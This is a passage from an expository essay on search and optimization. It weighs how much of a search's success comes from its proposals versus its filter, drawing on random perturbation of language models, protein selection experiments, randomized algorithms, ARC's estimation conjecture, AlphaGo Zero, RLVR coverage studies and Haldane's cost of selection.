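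The comparison makes guessing look better than it is, because voting also helps the standard methods. These reached about 79 per cent when Gan and Isola gave them 50 votes too. Some of the improvement is also only in formatting. In a test of a 3-billion-weight model on GSM8K, the guessing procedure answered 86.7 per cent of the questions correctly. On 19.0 per cent of the questions, the original model had already found the right number but written it in the wrong format. On another 12.3 per cent, the original model had got the number wrong and the guessing procedure got it right. So the random changes improved the model's mathematics as well as its formatting, but the mathematics improved less than the overall score might suggest.

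When Gan and Isola applied the same procedure to randomly initialized models without any pretraining, accuracy stayed near zero at every size. The random numbers they added to the weights were no worse than before, so the difference must lie in the starting weights.

In a much smaller experiment, Gan and Isola trained a simple network to continue curves such as straight lines, waves and sawtooth patterns. They then tried 1,000 random changes to its weights, looking for one that made it continue a particular straight line correctly.

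- Without pretraining, small changes hardly affected the shape of the network's output. Larger changes produced more variety, but none of the results were good continuations.
- After pretraining on many kinds of curve, the altered networks continued the line in many different ways, each resembling some kind of curve from the training. Several of them fitted the line well.
- After pretraining on straight lines alone, the original network already did the task almost perfectly, and the altered ones offered little variety.

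Because the model had been trained on varied curves, meaningless changes to its weights produced a range of sensible guesses about the curve. Something similar may happen in language models, though Gan and Isola say they cannot yet explain exactly when or why. They did find that the altered language models were specialists. A change that improved a model at one task often made it worse at others, and this effect was stronger in larger models. The filter therefore still matters, because it determines which specialist the system keeps.

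How many bits pretraining contributes is hard to say. A test with 3,000 guesses and no success shows only that the hit rate from a random start is probably below 1 in 1,000. Gan and Isola say the chance of guessing the weights of something like ChatGPT from scratch must be astronomically small. They are surely right, but nobody can measure that chance by sampling. We therefore have only a lower limit on the bits that the proposals contribute, although we know the filter's contribution quite well.

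Random guessing had worked on neural networks before. Gan and Isola recount that in 2001 the computer scientists Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio found that it solved some standard test problems, and concluded that the problems were too easy. A high hit rate can mean that the target is broad or that the proposals are good, and the identity distinguishes the two. The guesses in 2001 contained no knowledge, so a high hit rate meant that the total number of bits was small. With a pretrained model, the total may be enormous, but the proposals already contain most of it.

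Even these proposals cover only a limited range of solutions. The benefits of guessing seem to level off as the number of guesses and the size of the model increase. Gan and Isola suggest that further progress may require searching far from the original weights, where good solutions may again be too rare to find without a more structured search.

### Knowledge is not the same as selection

In *Worse Than Random*, Yudkowsky attributes evolution's power to selection, but just before repeating that claim he gives a different account of where a search gets its power. He describes a programmer whose hill-climber looks at four neighbouring points with fitness scores of 60, 55, 52 and 40. A formula gives them probabilities of 80, 10, 9 and 1 per cent, and a random number generator picks one. If the program works badly, the programmer adjusts the formula rather than looking for better random numbers.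 Yudkowsky concludes that all the power comes from the knowledge that fixes the probabilities, and none from "the remaining ignorance".

But knowledge can determine the proposals as well as the filter, and in the hill-climber most of it goes into the proposals. If the whole space contains a million points, considering only four neighbours narrows the possibilities by 17.9 bits before any is scored. The filter then changes the neighbours' chances from equal to 80, 10, 9 and 1 per cent, which narrows the possibilities by only 1.0 bit more.

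His claim about evolution works better if mutations carry no information about what an organism needs, which is largely true, leaving aside the dispute over biased variation. But even a random mutation changes only a small part of a genome that already works, so the candidates it produces are very far from random sequences. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, gives the example of the proteins that let us see red and green, which are about 96 per cent alike. Producing the green one from scratch would be extremely improbable, but producing it from the red one is fairly easy.

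Yudkowsky could reasonably reply that the genome works only because earlier generations went through selection, so earlier filtering supplied the knowledge in today's proposals. That may well be true, but it changes the period under discussion. The existing genome belongs to the proposals over a single generation, although much of what it contains may count as the work of selection over the whole history of life. The same question applies to Gan and Isola's search, because the good proposals came from pretraining, an earlier process of optimization.

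Counting everything that makes a search better than random as selection would also protect the claim, but would make it nearly trivial. taw (2009) argued in *If it looks like utility maximizer and quacks like utility maximizer*, a LessWrong post, that agents reliably behave as if they were maximizing something only where a selection process, such as evolution or a market, has shaped them. A commenter called timtyler asked whether exhaustive search counts as a selection process. If it does, the claim means little more than that one has to look for an optimum to find it, and if it doesn't, the claim is wrong, because exhaustive search can optimize.

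### Is a small chance of success already an achievement?

In the same discussion, two other commenters disagreed about whether the mere possibility of success deserves credit. Vladimir Nesov argued that the presence of selection doesn't mean selection is doing the optimizing. He called even a one-in-a-billion chance of inventing agriculture or flight, which gives selection a success to act on, "already a tremendous optimization power". This ability may go unnoticed until a new pressure leaves only a few survivors, but if it hadn't already existed, the pressure would have eliminated everyone.

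Cyan, the other commenter, replied that a possibility isn't optimization power, because nothing can be a success without a criterion for judging it. Nesov answered that you can't force cats to invent general relativity, whereas with a human mind the invention is possible, though rare. Cyan jokingly claimed to be able to do it with cats, given enough resources, time and cats, and explained that many things become possible with enough variation and the right selection. A useful concept of optimization power therefore has to take account of how descent with modification works, Cyan argued, and of the rate of change where there is no selection.

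Cyan is right that success needs a criterion. Both u and p are probabilities of hitting a target, so neither is defined without one. But stating a criterion doesn't change what a system proposes. Keefe and Szostak's mixture contained ATP binders before it reached the column. An observer can choose a target after the fact and still ask how likely the system was to hit it.

Nesov is right that most of the bits can be present before selection begins, but his figure doesn't show that they are. A hit rate of one in a billion leaves about 30 bits for the filter. To find how many bits the proposals contributed, we have to compare that rate with the baseline. A completely random source would have the same hit rate if the target took up a billionth of the space, and its proposals would contribute no bits. In the protein experiment, success was possible from the start, but the proposals contributed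 almost nothing.

Flight is different, because random behaviour would surely produce a working aircraft far less often than once in a billion tries. If the baseline is what cats do, a human mind with a one-in-a-billion chance of success may already have supplied hundreds of bits, though nobody knows how to calculate the number. Cyan's reply about breeding cats doesn't really count against this, because after enough generations of selection for physics, the animals that produced the theory would have very different ideas from the cats we know. Selection would have succeeded by changing the proposal distribution, which suggests the original one was inadequate.

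### What the baseline settles

The filter's term, log₂(1/p), doesn't contain u, so two people who agree on the target and the hit rate will agree on how many bits the filter supplies, even if they use different baselines. Changing the baseline changes only the proposals' term and therefore the total. In the example with a 40-bit target, the filter supplied 10 of 40 bits under the original reference measure, and 10 of 10 if the baseline is the proposals themselves.

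This makes percentages of credit nearly meaningless by themselves. The same 10 bits could be a quarter of the total or a fortieth, depending on the size of the starting space. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah says that in planning systems most of the action is in generating the plans, but to judge that claim we need to know what he is comparing the generated plans with.

A dispute among scientists about the size of protein space is partly of this kind. There are 20¹⁰⁰ possible chains of 100 amino acids, so any single chain is a 432-bit target. *How much of protein sequence space has been explored by life* calls this number and others like it straw men, and argues that there are many possible routes to a protein with a useful function. Keefe and Szostak's estimate of 1 in 10¹¹ need not conflict with this, because it is for one function, binding ATP. Chains that do something useful could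 be much more common. The parties need to agree on the target as well as the baseline before they can tell whether their claims conflict.

The identity also shows what is wrong with the arguments that Gyges criticises. Creationists sometimes calculate that a working protein has a chance of 1 in 10⁷⁷ or less, and conclude that evolution could not have found it. That calculation gives u, but a search depends on p, and the two can differ by any amount. Gyges thinks some arguments that advanced AI will almost certainly be hostile make the same mistake, because they rely on how large the space of possible minds is and how little of it is friendly. The objection is fair against anyone who argues from the size of the space alone, but showing that the draws are not uniform doesn't show that they favour the target. Gyges has to give separate reasons for expecting better odds, and mentions that AI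 systems learn from human data and that each new one resembles its predecessors. Whether those reasons are good enough depends on p, which the choice of baseline doesn't determine.

Other disagreements remain even when everyone uses the same baseline. One is whether the early ATP binders needed their attached RNA, which is a question for chemists, and the answer would change the estimated hit rate. Another is how far back to trace the knowledge in the proposals, which depends on what one is trying to explain. A breeder who wants to improve next year's wheat can take the existing plants as given, but someone explaining why wheat exists has to account for those plants too.

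The identity also does not account for the choice of target. Keefe and Szostak chose to look for proteins that bind ATP, and if they had put another molecule on the column, the same mixture would probably have given them different proteins. Someone who says selection deserves the credit may mean that the filter determines what the search finds. That can be true even when the filter supplies less than one bit, as it does for the largest model on Countdown.

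## Do the proposals have to be random?

Ashby's machine, the protein library and the altered language models all got their candidates from a random source. Yudkowsky argues in *Worse Than Random* that the randomness itself adds nothing, and that injecting it can improve a method only if some step of the method does worse than random. His example is a person standing in a lava pit, who would do better to run around at random than to stay put. But he argues that anyone who knows why staying put is so bad should generally be able to use that knowledge to find something better than running at random.

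Suppose every combination of the push-button lock is equally likely to be the right one. Random guessing is better than entering 0-0-0-0 every time, but it takes 160,000 tries on average, partly because it sometimes repeats combinations that have already failed. Working through the whole list in order never repeats one and takes about 80,000 tries on average, half as many, which is worth one bit of optimization.

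This advantage depends on the lock's combination staying the same. If the combination changed at random every second, a failed try would give no information about the next one, and entering 0-0-0-0 every time would work as well as any other strategy.

The list does much worse on the dial lock, whose tolerance of two lets 625 combinations work. Random guessing now takes 256 tries on average, but counting up from 0-0-0-0 takes about 50,500, because it spends 8,000 tries on each wrong first number before moving on. Someone who knows about the tolerance can beat both methods by using only the numbers 0, 5, 10 and 15. Exactly one of these works at each step, so trying all 256 combinations of them is sure to open the lock.

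| Method | Average tries, push-button lock | Average tries, dial lock |
|---|---|---|
| 0-0-0-0 forever | almost never opens | almost never opens |
| Random guessing | 160,000 | 256 |
| Counting up from 0-0-0-0 | 80,000 | 50,500 |
| Multiples of five only | almost never opens | 128.5 |
| Multiples of five, then all the rest | 80,000 | 128.5 |

A burglar who doesn't know which kind of lock he is facing can do reasonably well by guessing at random, but the method in the last row takes half as many tries on either kind. To think of that method, he only needs to know that the lock might have a tolerance.

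### The averaging argument

There is also a general argument for Yudkowsky's view. A randomized method amounts to picking at random from many fixed methods, one for each sequence of random numbers. Its expected performance is the average of theirs, so at least one of them must do at least as well. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, credits a compact version of this argument to a commenter called Nominull. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who took the other side in the debate, accepts it when the probabilities of the different problems are fixed. Steinhardt (2014) does too in *The Power of Noise*, an essay that mostly agrees with Aaronson, and so does probably everyone else who has thought about it.

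But the argument proves less than Yudkowsky claims. It shows that some fixed method does at least as well as the random one, but it doesn't show that any does better, and it doesn't identify the method. Yudkowsky quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who thought that there is always a nonrandomized way that "delivers better performance but requires more thought", and much of the dispute is about how much thought it requires.

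Yudkowsky tests his view on a case where the mathematics seems to favour randomness. The weighted majority algorithm combines yes-or-no predictions from several experts. Each expert starts with a weight of 1 and loses half their current weight after every mistake, and the algorithm gives whichever answer has more weight. If the best of n experts makes m mistakes, the algorithm makes at most 2.41(m + log₂ n) mistakes. A randomized version gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the weight, and its expected number of mistakes is at most 1.39m + 2 ln n. When the best of 16 experts makes 10 mistakes, the limits are 33.7 for the original and 19.4 for the randomized version.

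Both limits describe the worst case, in which events behave like an opponent who foresees the algorithm's prediction and makes it wrong. The proof for the randomized version assumes that this opponent can't foresee the random numbers. Yudkowsky points out that if the opponent knew them, the better limit would no longer hold. The improvement therefore comes from hiding the random numbers from the opponent, and the predictions themselves are no better.

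Where there is no opponent, he expects the original version to make fewer mistakes. He reports no test of this, but the arithmetic supports him. Suppose the answer with three quarters of the weight is right three quarters of the time. Always giving that answer leads to mistakes 25 per cent of the time, and giving it only three quarters of the time raises that to 37.5 per cent.

### Opponents, guarantees and computing time

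Yudkowsky accepts that randomness helps against a real opponent. A locksmith who knows that burglars count up from 0-0-0-0 can set the push-button lock to 19-19-19-19, so that they need all 160,000 tries. A burglar's best reply is to try the combinations in a secret random order, which brings the average back to 80,000 whatever combination the locksmith chooses. Yudkowsky thinks the randomness only prevents the opponent from using his intelligence. This example fits his view, since the random order does no better than counting up would on a lock that wasn't set to defeat it.

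Steinhardt thinks such cases are more common than Yudkowsky suggests. Yudkowsky writes about an opponent who is smarter than you and knows exactly how you choose, but someone losing at rock-paper-scissors to a slightly better player can also stop losing by choosing at random. Randomness can help even without an opponent. In a trial of a job-training programme, assigning people at random makes it unlikely that a factor the experimenters overlooked explains a difference in earnings between the groups. Without random assignment, the experimenters would have to model every factor that might matter, but they often run the trial because they know so little about those factors.

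Programmers also want guarantees that hold for any input. One of Steinhardt's examples is quicksort, which sorts a list by picking one item, separating the rest into smaller and larger items, and sorting each part the same way. If it always picks the first item, sorting a million items that are already in order takes about 500 billion comparisons. If it picks at random, sorting any list of a million different items takes about 25 million comparisons on average.

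Yudkowsky would prefer the programmer to work out which inputs are likely and design for those. Steinhardt replies that this makes software hard to reuse, because no single input can show whether an assumption about probabilities holds, and any program that calls the software has to satisfy the assumption too. Steinhardt seems to be right about software that strangers will use in ways its author can't foresee. The averaging argument doesn't help there, because it assumes the probabilities are known.

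A good fixed method can be very hard to find, even when one must exist. Steinhardt mentions properties that random networks have, but for which mathematicians either know no deterministic construction or found one only much later. Random proposals have a high hit rate in these cases, but knowing that rate doesn't provide a deterministic way to produce even one success.

Complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require, has a formal version of this question, called the P versus BPP problem. Suppose a randomized algorithm gives the right answer on every input with a probability of 99.9999999999 per cent, and runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The problem is whether there must also be a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm for the same task that is always right. Steinhardt wrote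 in 2014 that researchers generally believe the answer is yes but are far from proving it. He argues that if randomness were never useful, the answer should have been straightforward.

A yes answer would support only part of Yudkowsky's claim, because the deterministic algorithm could run in polynomial time and still be much slower than the randomized one. Steinhardt also expects any proof to rely on building good enough pseudo-random numbers rather than on careful reasoning about which inputs are likely.

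### Why pseudo-random numbers are good enough

A *pseudo-random* generator is a fixed formula that produces numbers without an obvious pattern. Suppose we number the push-button lock's combinations from 0 to 159,999. A simple generator adds 61,803 each time and subtracts 160,000 whenever the total is 160,000 or more. Starting from 0-0-0-0, it gives 7-14-10-3, then 15-9-0-6, then 3-3-10-9, and it produces every combination exactly once before repeating.

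In an ordinary search, numbers like these work as well as physical noise because the filter responds only to the candidate. The lock opens for the right combination whether a formula or the thermal noise in a circuit produced it. A generator causes trouble only if its pattern lines up with a pattern in the problem. For example, adding 8,000 each time would change only the first of the four numbers, and the generator would return to 0-0-0-0 after 20 tries. *Worse Than Random* argues that a generator has to be very poor for this to happen.

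Pseudo-random numbers may occasionally contain a hidden regularity that matches something in the problem and distorts the result. A commenter under *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* recalled a story, which he admitted might be apocryphal, about this happening to someone who used random points to calculate a complicated integral. Another commenter replied that modern generators are usually better than that and that physical ones are too slow for such work. A programmer can also repeat a pseudo-random sequence exactly when looking for a mistake. Physical noise is mainly worth the trouble against an opponent who might work out the formula.

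### Estimating a hit rate without samples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical AI safety research group, has a conjecture that resembles Yudkowsky's view but concerns estimation instead of search. ARC wants to estimate the average output of a computation, such as how often an AI system would do something catastrophic. A hit rate is the same kind of average, and people usually estimate it by drawing samples and counting hits. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how understanding a system can help. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples in total, and multiplying them gives 1 in 10¹⁸. Estimating the catastrophe's probability directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

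ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the claim that for any type of computation, some *mechanistic* estimator has an average squared error no greater than that of random sampling, for about the same amount of computing. The estimator may use a short explanation of the particular computation's structure. ARC has not defined "mechanistic" exactly, but roughly it means that the estimate never relies on assuming that unexamined cases resemble the examined ones. If a program outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs, sampling would put its average output close to 1. A mechanistic estimator would count only those hundred cases, unless something in the program's structure gave a reason to expect the same elsewhere.

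ARC's rule of thumb is that a mechanistic estimator avoids random sampling, so the conjecture is roughly that a deterministic estimator can match a random one. "Deterministic" is slightly too strict because, according to a 2026 overview by one of ARC's researchers, the estimator may choose at random which cases to examine, as long as it doesn't treat them as representative.

The best evidence so far comes from neural networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without running it. They start with the known distribution of its inputs and calculate, layer by layer, the averages of the signals inside the network, how the signals vary together, and some more complicated statistics. They prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently strict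 accuracy requirement, this takes less computing than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width, the number of units in each layer. The proof assumes units that compute polynomials, but the experiments used a more common type.

In networks 256 units wide, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the method is often slower than sampling because nobody has seriously tried to make it run fast, according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. ARC has since announced a contest to find better methods, starting with networks of eight hidden layers. The contest offers at least $100,000 in prizes and allows entrants to use sampling.

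Other random problems have given similar results. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports roughly matching sampling on several of them and falling further behind on one. None of these problems has any special structure to explain. A trained network has a great deal, and according to the 2026 overview, ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem with such structure. The principle is therefore still a conjecture, untested on the structured problems that matter most for ARC's purpose.

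Even a proof of the principle wouldn't provide a way to search. Anyone who knows how the push-button lock works can calculate that the hit rate is 1 in 160,000 without pressing a button, and still not know the combination. Someone with a perfectly accurate estimator could find it in at most 80 estimates, by estimating what share of the combinations beginning with 0 open the lock, then with 1, and so on, and repeating this for each later step. But the principle guarantees only the accuracy of sampling, and a sample of any practical size would almost always miss the working combination, so every share would be estimated at zero.

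### Searching with a poor memory

Someone looking for ideas needs varied candidates, and noise is one easy way to get them. Few of the problems people think about come with a list of possible answers, and working through a list also requires keeping track of one's place. Random guessing needs neither the list nor the tracking, and when there are many possibilities, it wastes little effort on repeats. Among the first 1,000 random tries on the push-button lock, only about three repeat an earlier one.

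A searcher who forgets past failures may even need randomness. Suppose someone's keys are in a coat with 90 per cent probability and in a drawer with 10 per cent, and the person forgets each failed check. If they always check the more likely place, then one time in ten they check the coat forever. If they choose at random each time, checking the coat three times in four, they find the keys after 1.6 checks on average, which is the best possible without memory. Someone with a memory would check the coat and then the drawer, which takes 1.1 checks on average. This fixed sequence beats random choice, consistent with the averaging argument, but a forgetful searcher can't follow it because they can't remember their place in it.

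Adding noise doesn't always improve a system, even when it seems to. In an example from *Worse Than Random*, a simple network trained on 70 blue cards and 30 red ones predicts blue with 90 per cent probability because it adjusts too strongly to each card. Its programmer mixes in random cards until the prediction falls to 70 per cent, and concludes that the network, like a brain, needs noise. Correcting the learning rule would be better, because the random cards also make real patterns harder to detect, such as seven blue cards always coming before three red ones. Yudkowsky adds that living things have adapted to unavoidable noise and might behave strangely without it, just as birds might become unstable in weaker gravity even though gravity doesn't help them fly.

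## What changes when survivors shape the next proposals?

A lock that clicks at each correct number takes about 80 tries to open instead of 160,000, because the burglar can keep the numbers that have clicked and vary only the rest. This is *cumulative selection*, in which the survivors of each round of filtering become the starting point for the next proposals.

The clicking lock and the silent one both require 17.3 bits, but the price grows differently. If the searcher can split a job of b bits into k equal parts and keep each gain, the draws for the parts add up instead of multiplying:

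draws in one round = 2ᵇ

draws in k rounds = k × 2^(b/k)

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) describes a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A blind search tries about fifty billion billion combinations on average before finding the right one. If the safe is defective and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, the search takes about 500 trials on average.

The searcher must also be able to keep each gain. Simon illustrates this with two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever the phone interrupts Tempus, his unfinished watch falls apart. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and makes a watch from ten of the larger ones, so he loses only a few parts' work when he is interrupted. With a 1 per cent chance of an interruption at each part, Simon calculates that Tempus takes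 about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. He counts only five parts' work for each of Hora's subassemblies, though a finished one takes ten, so the exact ratio is closer to 2,000.

Simon thought that complex organisms could similarly evolve in a reasonable time because stable intermediate forms preserve what chance has already put together. He warned against taking the numbers literally and suspected that the safe example exaggerates the reduction in search.

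### When partial success helps

The searcher must be able to detect partial success, but doesn't need a separate click for each correct number. On the lock that displays how many numbers are right, a burglar can start from 0-0-0-0 and change one number at a time. If the count rises, the new number is right, and if it falls, the old one was. He will open the lock in at most 77 tries.

Partial solutions must also be close to full solutions. On that lock, a combination with three right numbers is one change away from the one that works. If the manufacturer scrambled the display so that each wrong combination showed a fixed but arbitrary score, the burglar could learn nothing about a combination's neighbours from its score. He would do no better than if he tried every combination in turn. *Worse Than Random* states that, in general, hill-climbing fails if the neighbours of a good point are no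 more likely to be good than points picked at random.

Even where good points have good neighbours, a search can get stuck on a minor peak, where every small change makes things worse. Yudkowsky notes that species often get stuck this way, and that evolution has no mind to notice that it keeps testing the same combinations of genes.

### From the filter into the proposals

Once the burglar has found the first two numbers of the clicking lock, he tries only the 400 combinations that begin with them, which raises his hit rate from 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 400. This moves 8.6 bits in the accounting identity from the filter's term to the proposals' term, although the lock's mechanism hasn't changed.

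Keefe and Szostak's protein experiment also moved 32.5 of its 36.5 bits from the filter to the proposals. After the eighth round, about one in 16 proteins in the mixture was a binder, and nobody had needed to understand how the proteins worked.

A programmer who does understand the test can make the same transfer by reasoning. Simon and the computer scientist Allen Newell argued that a system with limited resources is intelligent to the extent that it makes actual solutions come up early among its candidates (Newell and Simon, 1976). One of their examples is the equation AX + B = CX + D. A crude generator proposes numbers and substitutes them for X. A better one subtracts CX and B from both sides, then divides by A − C. None of these steps changes the solution, so the generator already satisfies part of the test and reaches the answer without any failed candidates.

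Newell and Simon conclude that the amount of search does not measure intelligence. Chess programs of the time examined up to a million branches, while the best human players seldom considered more than a hundred. They thought brute force was an unpromising way to play good chess. In 1997, however, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion by examining around 200 million positions a second, so speed can make up for much of the knowledge missing from the proposals.

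In *The Test Incorporation Theory of Problem Solving*, Dietterich and Bennett name this transfer and illustrate it with a program that finds all pairs of full brothers in a database of family relationships. The naive version generates every possible group of two candidate brothers, a mother and a father, then checks whether the relationships hold. With 1,000 people in the database, that makes a trillion groups. A better version takes each man in turn, looks up his parents, and then looks up their other children. If families are small, it considers only a few thousand groups.

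They point out two limits that matter for dividing the credit between the proposals and the filter. First, a test contains only what is needed to recognise a solution. The test for brothers requires two shared parents, but it doesn't include the fact that nobody has more than two, which a programmer can also use to speed up the search. Some of the knowledge in good proposals must therefore come from outside the filter. Second, building the test into the generator makes it harder for a programmer to give the system a new problem by changing the test.

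People may make the same transfer without planning to. In the LessWrong discussions of babble and prune, participants roughly agreed that useful filters eventually become part of the babble. One suggested that a person's babble retrains on whatever passes the filter, until the person babbles what they wanted and needs no filter. Another thought that people have little direct control over their babble but can influence it over time by choosing how strictly to prune. The evidence is mostly introspection, though it fits how beginners deliberately check for mistakes that experts seldom make.

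AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, automatically used the results of its search to improve its proposals. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning. A search then looked ahead at how the game might continue, and usually found better moves than the network's first suggestions. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search selected and the winner of each game, then ran the search again with the improved network. The network started from random weights and learned only from games the program played against itself.

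*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) gives the program's strength on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. The full program scored 5,185, and the same network scored 3,055 when it played its first choice without any search. An earlier AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion in 2015, scored 3,144 with search. Training had therefore put enough of what the search found into the network's first choices to make them nearly as strong as that earlier program.

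The search still contributed a great deal. By the Elo formula, a gap of 2,130 points means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Training had also improved the filter, because the search relied on the network's own estimates of who was winning.

### Does reinforcement learning widen what a model can solve?

Developers of language models run a similar loop on problems whose answers a program can check. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, the model writes several answers to each problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training changes the model's weights to make right answers more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before or only makes it more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

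Researchers usually measure coverage by *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is right. Training can raise pass@1, the model's reliability on a single try, while lowering pass@256, the share of problems it can solve with many tries. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10 per cent of the time, and training raises its success rate on the first to 90 per cent but lowers it on the second to zero. Pass@1 then rises from 10 to 45 per cent, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100 to 50.

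Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models with one try, but the original models overtook them as the number of tries grew. This held in several families of models. On one set of mathematics problems, with 128 tries each, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more of them than its trained version.

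Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on 25 GSM8K problems that it had solved, but less than 5 per cent of the time. For 24 of them, at least one answer contained sound reasoning. They conclude that the original model limits what this kind of training can achieve, and that training on a stronger model's solutions can go beyond that limit.

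Later studies found similar effects. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised the pass@1 of a 14-billion-weight model by 2.1 percentage points and lowered its pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that the training changes which answers a model produces without reshaping its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 usually falls but dispute the conclusion. During training, the model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If even one succeeds, the model's success rate is probably high enough that at least one of 256 attempts would almost certainly succeed. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can narrow the range of answers the model gives, and most of the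 training goes into such problems. In their experiment, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised pass@1 only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

The trained model solved some problems that the original model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the original had solved. Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult tests. Such training can only make the failed answers less likely, which leaves more probability for other answers.

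Many training methods can't learn from problems where every sampled answer fails. They compare each answer's score with the average for its group, so eight equal failures produce no change. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got around this by having a teacher model write solutions to about 20 problems per round, some barely within the model's reach and some just outside it. Ordinary reinforcement learning followed. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. Coverage can therefore grow, but the teacher supplied new proposals, so the result doesn't show that the filter alone can widen coverage.

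*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) is better evidence on that point. Reinforcement learning applied directly to models taken partway through pretraining raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the models had first been trained on correct solutions to the same questions, it raised only pass@1. However, 32 tries are too few to reveal very rare solutions.

Rare solutions seem most at risk. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that training is safest on problems the model already solves fairly often, and recommends protecting the original model's behaviour on those it solves only occasionally. If a problem has a hit rate of 1 in 1,000, eight attempts in each of 20 passes have only a 15 per cent chance of producing at least one success. Meanwhile, training on other problems keeps changing the model and may remove the rare solution before it reaches the checker.

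The dispute is partly about what counts as solving a problem. A language model normally gives every possible answer some probability, so failing 256 times may only mean that its hit rate is low. A model with a hit rate of 1 in 1,000 will fail 256 times in a row 77 per cent of the time. If training raised the rate to 1 in 50, the higher pass@256 could be described equally well as a new ability or as an existing solution becoming more likely.

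With practical numbers of tries, ordinary RLVR seems mostly to trade coverage for reliability, and how much coverage it loses depends on which problems the training concentrates on. Most of this evidence comes from open models with 7 to 32 billion weights. Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled training widened coverage, so this tradeoff may not hold for the largest training runs.

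### How much a verdict can teach

A pass/fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, and carries that much only when both results are equally likely. Otherwise the average is lower:

bits per verdict = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

If 1 in 1,000 proposals succeeds, a success gives the searcher about 10 bits of information but almost never happens. A failure gives only 0.0014 bits because the searcher expected it, so the average is about 0.011 bits per test.

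| Hit rate | Average bits per verdict | Verdicts needed per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 8 | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.29 | 3.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 88 |
| 1 in 160,000 | 0.00012 | 8,500 |

This also shows why the clicking lock is so easy to open. A first press on it has a 1 in 20 chance of producing a click, so it yields about 2,400 times as much information as a first try on the silent lock. Dietterich and Bennett use a number-guessing game as an example of a search that improves as the answers come in. If the number is between 1 and 100, a player who hears only "right" or "wrong" may need 100 guesses, but one who also hears "too high" or "too low" can halve the range each time and needs at most seven.

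*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, applies this kind of calculation to language models. Models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Ord estimates that during most of pretraining, each token gives the model about 3 bits to learn from. In reinforcement learning, a model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets a single verdict, so it learns from less than 0.0001 bits per token. On tasks that take a million tokens, the figure is a hundred times lower.

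Ord's figures allow a full bit per verdict, but at a hit rate of 1 in 1,000, attempts of 10,000 tokens would provide only one bit for about every 880,000 tokens. A longer successful answer doesn't provide more information, because the model drew the answer from its own proposal distribution and only the verdict comes from outside.

Ord notes that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a model may learn much less from either source. Scoring partial success could provide more than one bit per attempt. Some bits are also more useful than others. Knowing whether a proof is correct, for example, is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Reinforcement learning has clearly worked well on mathematics and programming, but Ord guesses that models will improve less on tasks they don't practise than on those they do.

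The calculation also makes the RLVR results less surprising. A few verdicts can carry enough information to select among the methods a model already has, but far too little to specify a long new one. The model has to find that method by chance or get it from a teacher.

### The cost of natural selection

In 1957 the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane worked out a similar limit for evolution. Suppose a better variant of a gene starts at frequency p₀ in a population. Until every individual carries it, the population reproduces less well than it could, and Haldane added up this shortfall over all the generations it takes. *Selection As Noisy Channel*, a blog post that collects results of this kind, gives the derivation. If the variant has a small advantage s and has reached frequency p, the shortfall in that generation is about s(1 − p), and the frequency rises by about sp(1 − p). The shortfall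 per unit of frequency gained is therefore 1/p, and adding this up from p₀ to 1 gives:

total cost = ln(1/p₀) nats

The advantage s cancels out because under stronger selection the population loses more potential offspring in each generation, but the process takes fewer generations. For a variant that starts in one individual in a thousand, the total is 6.9 nats, which means the population loses potential offspring equal to roughly seven times its own size over the whole process. The formula is the same logarithm that gives the filter's contribution in a single round of selection. It is exact only in simple models, and sexual reproduction changes it somewhat.

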